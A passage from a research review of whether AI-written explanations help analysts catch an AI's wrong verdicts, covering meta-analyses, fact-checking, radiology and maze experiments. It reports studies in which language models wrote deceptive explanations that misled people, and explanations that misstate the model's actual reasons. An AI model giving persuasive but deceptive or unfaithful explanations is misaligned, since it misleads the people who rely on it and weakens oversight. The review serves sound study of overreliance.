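| No AI | All | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Bare verdicts | All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |
| Bare verdicts | Without five outlying results | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 15% |
| Bare verdicts | Without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 53% |
| Bare verdicts | Studies at low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | – |

In the used-car experiment, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.52 would be about six points and an effect of 0.09 about one point. The verdict therefore seems to provide most of the benefit. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 would not give the verdict's exact effect, though, because the two averages come from different sets of studies.

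Even the one point may be an overestimate. The average benefit over bare verdicts was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some risk and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Common problems included poor reporting of how researchers assigned people to groups, and removing participants after assignment. Haag was fairly lenient, rating studies as low-risk if their only problem was that they had not published an analysis plan in advance. When the alternative was no AI at all, the low-risk studies instead showed a larger benefit than the others, although the difference was not significant.

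Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting, but the figures only partly support this. Removing five outlying results cut I² from 50% to 15% and barely changed the average, so most of the experiments are compatible with roughly the same small effect. Dropping extreme results nearly always reduces I², and explanations may really have had an unusual effect in those five cases. Even so, a company would need a reason to expect its own explanations to work much better than average.

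The average effect did not differ significantly between the three types of explanation. It was 0.11 for explanations that showed which facts had influenced the verdict, 0.07 for those that gave similar examples, and −0.02 for those that described what would have changed the verdict.

A small average effect could also come from larger effects that cancel out. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for such effects among 200 people who estimated prices with an AI's help. They counted how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations were directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and their sense that the AI was responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more mistakes. The researchers randomised the explanations but not the attitudes,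 so they can't be sure that the attitudes caused the mistakes.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered only nine articles, found that people did better with explained verdicts than without AI, but that the benefit over bare verdicts was small and not statistically significant. Haag's 2026 estimate of that benefit is similar, and it reaches significance mainly because it draws on more data.

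A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues sounds far more pessimistic, but it uses a much harder standard than Haag's. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises it as finding that, across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In the first section's example, the same results showed a gain of nine points over unaided people, no gain from explanations, and a loss of one point against the AI alone.

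Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison bears on whether to keep a person in the process. A company deciding whether its triage screen should give that person explanations needs Haag's second comparison. That comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of explanations, because some of the studies that Haag counts as having no explanation displayed the AI's confidence along with its verdict.

The average may also be a poor guide to the written explanations in current triage products. Haag's three categories come from older methods, which typically highlight or rank the facts behind a verdict, while a language model writes a fluent paragraph. The experiments with medical students, proposals and used cars are closer to current products in this respect. So is Marusich and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, in which explanations led people to follow the AI more but didn't significantly change their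 accuracy. Haag also excluded studies in which the same people worked both with and without explanations. This avoids confusing the effect of explanations with that of practice, but it rules out studies designed like the MIT Solve experiment.

Finally, Haag's analysis covers accuracy but not time. If an explanation takes 20 seconds to read, an analyst would spend an hour reading 180 of them. With a gain of one percentage point, that hour would produce about two more correct decisions, but the analyst could have used it for six more ten-minute reviews. If a good explanation instead cut each review from ten minutes to eight, the 180 reviews would take six hours less.

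## Why explanations persuade when the verdict is wrong

In several of these experiments, people accepted more of the AI's wrong verdicts when they could read reasons for them. This is due partly to how language models write and partly to how people read.

### A plausible case for either verdict

Suppose an email from a supplier tells the accounts department that its bank details have changed. A language model could write either of these explanations:

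- *Malicious.* The email asks for payment to a new account before a Friday deadline. It comes from a domain that is five weeks old and gives no phone number for checking the change. These are common signs of invoice fraud.
- *Not malicious.* The email continues an existing conversation with the supplier and quotes the correct invoice number. It passes the sender-authentication checks and has no links or attachments. These features fit a routine change of bank details.

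Every fact in both explanations could be true. A fraudster who has read the earlier messages can quote them from a lookalike domain, and a supplier that has changed its name may write from a new domain. The explanations differ in which facts they leave out, and an analyst who sees only one of them can't tell what is missing. The analyst could settle the matter by phoning the supplier, but not by judging which explanation is better written.

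Bayes' rule shows how much a convincing explanation should change the analyst's mind:

odds that the verdict is right = odds before reading × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

Consider an AI that is right 80% of the time and writes convincing explanations for 95% of its right verdicts and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation raises the probability that its verdict is right only from 80% to 81%. An unconvincing explanation is more informative, since it lowers the probability to 67%, but analysts will seldom see one.

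Mistakes in an explanation's content can reveal much more than its style about whether the verdict is right. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for checking Chinese misinformation, reports flawed explanations in 91.2% of cases where the model reached a wrong conclusion and 8.8% where it reached a right one. At those rates, finding a flaw in the explanation for a verdict with an 80% chance of being right would lower that chance to 28%. The two percentages add up to 100, so they may instead be shares of all the flawed explanations, but either way most of the flaws occurred with wrong conclusions. The reader still has to find the flaw, and a well-written false statement looks just like a true one.

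Preference training, which teaches a model to write responses that people like, can make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well raters, mostly other language models, could judge an answer after reading the model's justification. For one small model, they looked at school maths answers that were wrong but that raters had accepted when they saw no justification. With justifications, raters caught 71.7% of these wrong answers before the model went through preference training and 60.2% afterwards.

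Among seven models, the more accurate ones tended to write justifications that made errors harder to detect. This may be partly because strong models make their remaining mistakes on hard questions. Zhu and colleagues partly controlled for this by scoring easy and hard answers separately. A more accurate AI gives analysts fewer errors to catch, but they may catch a smaller share of them.

### Neutral prose and open persuasion

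In an experiment, Marusich and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation. They asked GPT-4o to simply explain its prediction, to explain it in a persuasive style, or to explain it using propaganda and logical fallacies. They expected people to follow the AI more, and become less accurate, as the persuasion got stronger.

Neither expectation was confirmed. Reliance increased significantly only with the neutral explanations. The increase was close to significant with the mildly persuasive ones and smaller with the propaganda, perhaps because the propaganda was so obvious. One text, for example, described a woman "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

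The neutral explanation for the same woman was calmer but just as one-sided. GPT-4o had predicted that she earned more than $108,000 a year. Her 28-hour working week should count against that prediction, but the explanation accounted for it by noting that executives often get bonuses and stock options. A reader might discount an argument written like an advertisement but accept it when it is written like a report. The experiment doesn't show that plain prose persuades better than propaganda, though, because the only significant difference was between neutral explanations and bare predictions.

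In exploratory analyses, discernment seemed weaker in all three groups with explanations, and people took much longer to decide after reading propaganda. Everyone learned whether each decision was right after making it, so they had more chances to notice the AI's mistakes than most analysts have.

### Length and confident wording

People also think an AI is more likely to be right when its explanation is longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 members of the public to estimate the probability that a model's answers to general-knowledge and academic questions were correct.

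The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

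In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and stated confidence. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, the short ones were 24 to 34, and the rest gave no reasons. People's confidence rose with each increase in length. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is moderate evidence that the extra text did not affect discrimination.

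A colleague who writes a full page about an email has probably spent time investigating it, so length may be a reasonable clue to effort. A language model can write a full page whether or not it has found anything useful.

Readers did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a better system by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's confidence was closer to the true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But matching the wording to internal confidence would not help when the model is confident in a wrong answer, and the researchers have not tested it with analysts.

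Asking the AI for more reasons may only produce more persuasive text, and a reply from the same model is not an independent check. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used them in three tasks. Some of those who relied on the chatbot most had doubts and asked follow-up questions, but then accepted the false information. The study did not vary the chatbot's replies at random, so it can't show that they changed people's minds.

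### Valid arguments from false facts

A false explanation can move people further from the truth than a wrong label alone. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw AI feedback, either a label alone or a label with an explanation, and could revise their ratings. The feedback was wrong about half the time. The researchers produced the deceptive explanations by having the language model GPT-3 complete phrases such as "This is FALSE because" for true headlines.

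| Change in belief, in points | False headlines labelled true | True headlines labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanation accounts for about 30% of the total effect in both columns. Most of the harm came from the wrong verdict itself, as in the experiment with medical students.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest the reason may be that false explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that many people already leaned towards the correct answer, so honest feedback left their ratings little room to move. The comparison between deceptive and honest explanations was not preregistered, and it is weaker evidence than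 the comparison with bare labels.

An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports that the honest and deceptive texts did not differ significantly in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity. A mistake in its table of examples shows how hard such texts are to tell apart. The table lists the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and labels an explanation about matte black paint as honest. Flight recorders are bright orange, the colour given in the explanation labelled deceptive. The error may be only in the table, and the 2025 paper leaves out the results for trivia questions like this one.

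The logic of the explanations mattered too. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All emails from approved suppliers are safe, and this supplier is approved, so the email is safe" is valid, but its first premise is false. "The email has no attachment, so it is safe" is invalid, even if the email has no attachment.

When the AI labelled a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less on average if the explanation was invalid. When it labelled a true headline false, validity made no significant difference. Spotting an invalid argument requires only careful reading, whereas spotting a false premise usually requires knowledge or checking the evidence. A model that reasons more consistently may therefore avoid the mistakes analysts notice most easily.

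### How much harm wrong explanations do

An early fact-checking experiment found that right and wrong explanations had very different effects. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers each judge 20 claims as true or false. The claims were written by other people to be hard to check. The explanations came from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, which was right about 78% of the claims.

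| Accuracy of people shown | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% |

The last total is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

Overall, ChatGPT's explanations helped compared with no help. They raised accuracy by 26 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so ChatGPT had to be right only 35% of the time to break even. Compared with reading the passages, the explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong, for a break-even of 70%. ChatGPT's accuracy was only slightly above that, and the explanations' overall advantage over the passages was one point.

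When people did resist a wrong explanation, the reason they gave most often was that it contradicted itself (41% of reasons). In one case, ChatGPT labelled a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. Current models probably contradict themselves less often.

Si and colleagues had no group that saw verdicts without explanations, so they could not tell how much of the harm came from the explanations. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a later fact-checking experiment that included such a group, although these participants also saw the AI's certainty score. The 208 participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation and 39.5% with one. For right verdicts, the figures were 72.8% and 76.1%. Neither these explanations nor ones that described the AI's reasons for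 uncertainty significantly changed reliance.

These results don't contradict Si and colleagues, whose 14-point loss includes the effect of the wrong verdict as well as the explanation. The task here also made mistakes easier to avoid, because participants could ask for more research instead of guessing and could open two evidence documents with a click. All but three participants opened the evidence at least once. Access to evidence may not be enough if there is a lot to read. When Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's explanation together with ten passages, accuracy was still only 43% on claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

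Explanations may help more when readers have no other way to judge an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates science and maths problems that most of them could not solve, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong.

| People shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment (points) |
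|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their table doesn't support this, because discernment was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and the full reasoning did as well as the two-sided arguments. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so chance could account for most of these differences. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw the two-sided arguments. Similarly, in the experiment by Si and colleagues, two-sided arguments reduced people's errors when ChatGPT was wrong but increased them when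 it was right.

Discernment rose here and seemed to fall in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, perhaps because the readers differed in how well they could judge an answer without an explanation. The participants here had almost no way to judge a bare answer to a physics problem, so even an imperfect argument was useful. The people judging students and incomes could already see the relevant facts. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on maths problems. Language models that judged answers without any reasoning of their own were right 55% of the time, and justifications raised this to 85%. Nineteen students judged 84% of the answers correctly without justifications and 81% with them.

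The task and the quality of the explanation also matter. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People were right 48.5% of the time with a bare prediction, 55.5% with an explanation by an expert and 72.5% with one by a language model, while the model alone was right 60% of the time. The language model's explanations also led people to correct more of its wrong predictions, though fewer than half. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so people can check an explanation against the question, but an explanation of a security alert may depend on records the analyst has not opened.

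### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what led the AI to its verdict. Many explanations are justifications that a model writes after reaching its verdict. In their experiment, Marusich and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to give its prediction before its explanation. A language model writes its text in order, so the stated reasons could not have influenced the prediction. They may still have matched what did influence it, but the procedure did not ensure this.

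Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can influence the answer, but they are not necessarily a complete or accurate account of how the model reached it. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that models do not always follow their written reasoning, and that correct reasoning is only loosely related to correct answers. The leading AI companies appear to show users summaries of this reasoning, which are even further removed from how the model reached its answer.

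Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something that should not affect the verdict. For example, they could add the line "A scanner found this email safe" to a malicious email. If the verdict changes to "not malicious" but the explanation mentions only the sender and the wording, the explanation has left out the cause. Repeating this with many emails gives the share of changed verdicts whose explanations mention the added line. A high share for one kind of line doesn't guarantee a high share for another.

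People seem poor at recognising which explanations describe the AI's actual process. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful, although a different model had written them after the AI had answered. They rated only 56.5% of DeepSeek R1's own reasoning as helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found that reasoning helpful, compared with 36% when they did not. However, they judged only 56% of answers correctly when they found it helpful, compared with 67% when they did not. Participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

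A faithful explanation, one that gives the AI's actual reason for its verdict, can still mislead. Suppose an AI classifies the supplier's email as harmless because it continues an existing conversation, and its explanation gives that reason. The reason is a bad one if a fraudster has copied the conversation, and an analyst who finds it as convincing as the AI's developers did will make the same mistake.

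An unfaithful explanation can still contain useful facts. Suppose the AI classifies the email as malicious because its layout resembles earlier attacks, but the explanation cites the five-week-old domain. The analyst can look up the registration date, which is evidence about the email whether or not it influenced the AI. For a decision about one email, the truth and relevance of the stated facts matter more than whether the explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning.

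Faithfulness matters more when someone uses the explanation to predict or correct the AI's behaviour. If the security team believes that the AI checks domain ages, the team may stop checking them itself. It may also try to prevent false alarms by adding the supplier's new domain to an approved list, but the AI keeps flagging the emails because of their layout. And if an analyst discovers that the domain is ten years old, the stated reason is wrong, but the email still resembles earlier attacks and may be malicious.

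## When explanations help analysts catch errors

In the LSAT experiment, readers corrected more of the AI's wrong answers because they could check its explanation against the question. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) base a general theory on this kind of checking. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't help people do this.

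### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose an AI judges whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only the verdict "yes" has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws its route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

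The check can prove only that the answer is yes, which it does when the route is clear. If the route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may have another. If the AI's verdict is "no", it has no route to draw.

Security alerts are often lopsided in the same way. A link to a fake login page can prove that an email is malicious, but a single record can rarely prove that an email is harmless, because the sign of an attack may be somewhere nobody has looked. The seeded error that Microsoft's analysts missed so often was a verdict of "not malicious".

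If a person can always tell when the AI is right, and solves the case alone when it isn't, their accuracy is:

accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

Here a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy without help, assuming that their errors are independent. Even a poor AI can help if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld give the example of sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. With its help, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and someone who is right 50% of the time would reach 55%.

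Fok and Weld tested the theory against 29 results from earlier studies, checking whether people given an AI's answers and explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let them verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. Those three are weak evidence against the theory, because people also beat both baselines when they saw the AI's answers and confidence scores without explanations. The results fit the theory almost suspiciously well, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

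Checking also has to save time. If checking an explanation takes c minutes, settles a share v of cases, and leaves the rest for a full investigation of s minutes, the average time per case is:

time with checking = c + (1 − v) × s

This is less than s only if c is less than v × s. A two-minute check that settles 80% of ten-minute cases cuts the average to four minutes. If it settles only 10%, the average rises to 11 minutes, and the analyst would do better to ignore the explanation. A check can fail to settle a case when the AI is right for the wrong reason, as Fok and Weld point out. An analyst who finds the flaw may then reject a correct verdict or have to start again.

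### Mazes with a highlighted path

Analysts can also accept the verdict without checking anything. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the risk of relying on the AI. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice that depends on the effort required and the rewards on offer.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, and an analyst would spend up to 30 minutes to avoid one wrong decision. Accepting a verdict unchecked then carries an expected loss equivalent to six minutes of work. That is less than a ten-minute investigation, so the analyst accepts. With the two-minute check above, using the explanation takes four minutes on average, including any full investigation that follows, so the analyst checks. If the explanation takes seven minutes to check, the average rises to nine minutes and the analyst accepts the verdict again. If a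 full investigation takes only five minutes, the analyst will do one with or without an explanation. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only when the task is too laborious to do unaided and the explanation is quick enough to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas on 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

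| Study | New participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Highlighted path or bare verdict, in mazes of three sizes | Path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50), with no clear effect in the smaller ones |
| 2 | 170 | Path written out as "left, up, right" and so on | More overreliance than with the highlighted path, and no clear difference from a bare verdict |
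| 3 | 31 | Path that stopped at the wall, or turned blue beyond it | Less overreliance than with a bare verdict, and none at all with the blue path |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | People put a higher value on explanations that were easier to read or came with harder mazes |

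The second study is the most relevant to triage products. The written path contained the same moves as the highlighted one, but people had to trace it on the maze themselves, word by word, and the benefit disappeared. Similarly, if a paragraph mentions six facts about an alert without linking to the records behind them, the analyst has to look up each record to check them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the highlighted path would help in the medium-sized mazes too, but it didn't. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. This may be right, but researchers need a way to decide in advance which mazes count as hard, or they could explain away a failed prediction by reclassifying the maze.

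The blue path is also less useful than its perfect score suggests. Only 15 people saw it, and an AI that can mark where its own path crosses a wall could reject the path instead.

More importantly, every mistake in these experiments was visible to anyone who looked. The studies therefore show when people are willing to check, but not whether checking would expose a language model's mistakes. An explanation that leaves out the decisive fact gives the analyst no visible mistake to notice.

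### Hard work and hard judgement

An experiment with short biographies seems to contradict the maze studies. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to choose which of five professions each biography described. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly, and measured each one's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI.

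Highlights reduced agreement with the AI's mistakes on easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as difficulty increased and disappeared for the hardest ones. Explanations helped only with the hardest mazes. The interaction with difficulty was significant (p = 0.039), but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups at any difficulty level when they measured the AI's influence against unaided decisions.

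The tasks in the two experiments were hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one clear answer, and a drawn path is still easy to check. A biography is hard to classify when it could describe either a physician or a surgeon. It takes no longer to read than an easy one, but highlighting the word "patients" doesn't help anyone decide between the two.

Some hard alerts in a security queue are laborious to check, and others are ambiguous. When only one of 40,000 log records is decisive, an explanation that points to it could save an hour. An alert may be ambiguous because an administrator ran an unusual command that an intruder might also have run. An explanation can describe the command in detail, but the analyst still has to find out why the administrator ran it.

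### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

The best result for explanations among professionals comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. This produced 2,020 assessments. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups saw different kinds of advice from GPT-4, by then an old model:

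- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification

The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a brief diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with a list (3.2 to 16.3). Neither of those groups was significantly more accurate than the control group.

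The 7.2 points come from comparing short explanations with long ones as much as from comparing no explanation with some, because the brief advice could include some reasoning. In the paper's example, the brief advice mentions a mass in the eye and growths in the liver before concluding that the patient has cancer. The brief advice averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version.

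GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 diagnoses right instead of 15. If the other 19 diagnoses were equally good in both versions, the extra correct one could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. The step-by-step group still did significantly better than the brief group in a regression that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But they found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasons, 90% with a brief diagnosis and 96% with a list. These percentages come from only eight cases, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. As Spitzer and colleagues note, it also leaves out cases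 where the advice may have mattered most.

Other adjustments make the size of the gap uncertain. After adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills, the paper reports that the step-by-step group's lead over the brief group is 7.0 points, which is no longer significant (p = 0.081). But it gives the same figures in a comparison with the control group, so they may describe the brief group's lead over control. If so, the step-by-step group's lead over the brief group would be about 8 points. Adjusting for decision time and the length of the advice and answers reduces the lead to 2.5 points, but everyone in a group read the same advice, so this analysis can't properly separate the effect of length from the effect of format.

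With only 23 or 24 radiologists in each of these two groups, a few unusually good ones could also have affected the result. Another 42 people agreed to take part but didn't finish, which could have unbalanced the groups if one kind of advice led more people to drop out.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped the radiologists to identify and correct the AI's mistakes. Their figures for how often radiologists overruled the AI only partly support this:

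| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 69–75% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 70% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 20–37% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists given step-by-step reasons overruled far more wrong diagnoses than radiologists given a list, but no more than radiologists given a brief diagnosis. They did better than the group given a brief diagnosis because they had one more correct diagnosis to follow and followed the correct ones more often.

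They even followed 94% of the correct diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation, compared with 81% in the brief group. They were right to follow them, but this suggests that they weren't judging each diagnosis by the quality of its reasoning. Perhaps the explanations directed them to the relevant part of the scan, where they could see for themselves that the diagnosis fitted.

It is still valuable for analysts to follow more correct verdicts. Analysts in the phishing trial dismissed about one in eight of the attacks that the agent had correctly flagged, and better explanations might have prevented some of those mistakes. But GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so the experiment doesn't meet Fok and Weld's standard that a person and an AI together should do better than either alone.

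### Evidence one click away

In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could click to open the AI's two source documents. Explanations did not significantly change how often participants relied on the AI, but they seemed to make people read less. 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim when they had no explanations, compared with 55–57% when they had them, depending on the kind of explanation.

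People may have used the explanations as summaries, which would save time if the summaries are accurate. Reading less did no measurable harm here, but the documents were short. If explanations also lead an analyst with hundreds of log entries to read less, the analyst may not open the record that contradicts the verdict.

Convenience probably explains much of the high level of checking. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people followed links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time, or about 7% for health questions. Analysts may therefore check far more often when a triage product shows the original record beside the explanation than when it sends them to another system.

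The design also affected the result. In a pilot, people had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true, and several read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then limited people to five minutes per claim and instead asked them whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. These changes made the task more like triage, but the pilot shows that the verdict can matter less when people have good access to evidence.

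Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. This is only a correlation, but if it held in a security team, the analysts most likely to accept a wrong verdict would also be the least likely to see the evidence against it.

### Reasons on both sides and stated doubts

Another way to make people look at the evidence is to withhold the verdict and give reasons for and against each answer. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this with 375 people in Germany, who estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

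| What people saw | Average score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Reasons for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's estimate and the reasons | 0.201 | 57 |
| Reasons for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The scores did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with only four decisions per person, but the extra time was significant. When people had to ask for the reasons, 63% did so in every round.

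The theory of verifiability may explain the poor result. The reasons were characteristics, such as a university degree or a part-time job, that had raised or lowered the AI's estimate of a person's income. Nobody can verify a stranger's income from such a list, however fairly it presents both sides. But Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues on house prices, where a similar display improved decisions without taking more time. House prices are no easier to verify from a list of features, so verifiability may not fully explain the poor result.

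Two-sided displays may also change which answer people lean towards rather than how well they tell the answers apart. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured the two separately among 290 people who looked for themes in texts, using five displays that included evidence without a recommendation. As the title suggests, the displays differed more in bias than in performance. A change in bias could still help a security team if it made analysts slower to dismiss attacks, though it would also cause more false alarms.

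Stating how certain the AI is seems a more direct remedy. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used the verdict 63% of the time when the AI's stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low. The researchers had chosen equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at each level, so the stated certainty was no guide to whether a verdict was right. In a real product, relying more on high-certainty verdicts would help if the AI were wrong more often when it was unsure.

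Explaining the AI's uncertainty in words did not significantly reduce people's use of wrong verdicts. They used 32% of them when they saw reasons for the uncertainty and 36% when they did not. Some participants found these explanations confusing. One confusing explanation dealt with the claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. It quoted a headline denying that a professor had said this as evidence against the claim, then quoted part of the same headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as evidence for it. An analyst would have to read the whole headline to discover the mistake.

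Highlighting is useful when the marked passage settles the question. In an example from Fok and Weld, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopaedia. The reader doesn't need to read any further. In their second example, the AI highlights praise for the special effects when the question is whether a film review is positive. The reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

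Many highlighting tools mark the words that most affected the model's prediction, for example by deleting each word and measuring how the output changes (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). These highlights help an analyst only if the words that affected the prediction are also good evidence about the case.

### One alert explained in two ways

Suppose an employee's account signs in from London at 9:00 and from Singapore at 9:20. Nobody can travel that fast, so a detection rule raises an alert. The AI's verdict is "not malicious", and it could explain this in either of these ways:

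- *Hard to check.* The activity is consistent with normal remote working. The user has a low risk score, and the sign-in resembles earlier alerts that turned out to be false alarms.
- *Easy to check.* The Singapore address belongs to the company's own VPN, a service that routes staff connections through its servers (link to the address list). The employee's registered laptop connected to the VPN at 9:18 (link to the connection record). She approved the sign-in on her usual phone (link to the sign-in record). The investigation did not cover what the account did afterwards.

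The first explanation may be true and may even describe how the AI reached its verdict. But the analyst doesn't know which earlier alerts it refers to or what went into the risk score, and would have to investigate from the beginning to check the verdict.

With the second explanation, the analyst can open three records and compare the address, the laptop and the times. The links need to lead to the original records, because an AI that has misread a record may also misquote it. If the laptop turns out to belong to someone else, the explanation is wrong, and the analyst can start investigating from that discrepancy.

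Even if all three records are correct, they explain only why the sign-in seemed to come from Singapore. An intruder who controlled the employee's laptop and had tricked her into approving the request would leave the same records. The last sentence of the explanation therefore matters as much as the links, because it lists what the analyst still has to check, such as whether the account has started forwarding its email to an outside address.

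If that whole check takes two minutes and a full investigation takes ten, the second explanation saves time when the check settles more than one in five such alerts.

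## Expertise and timing: who reads the explanation, and when

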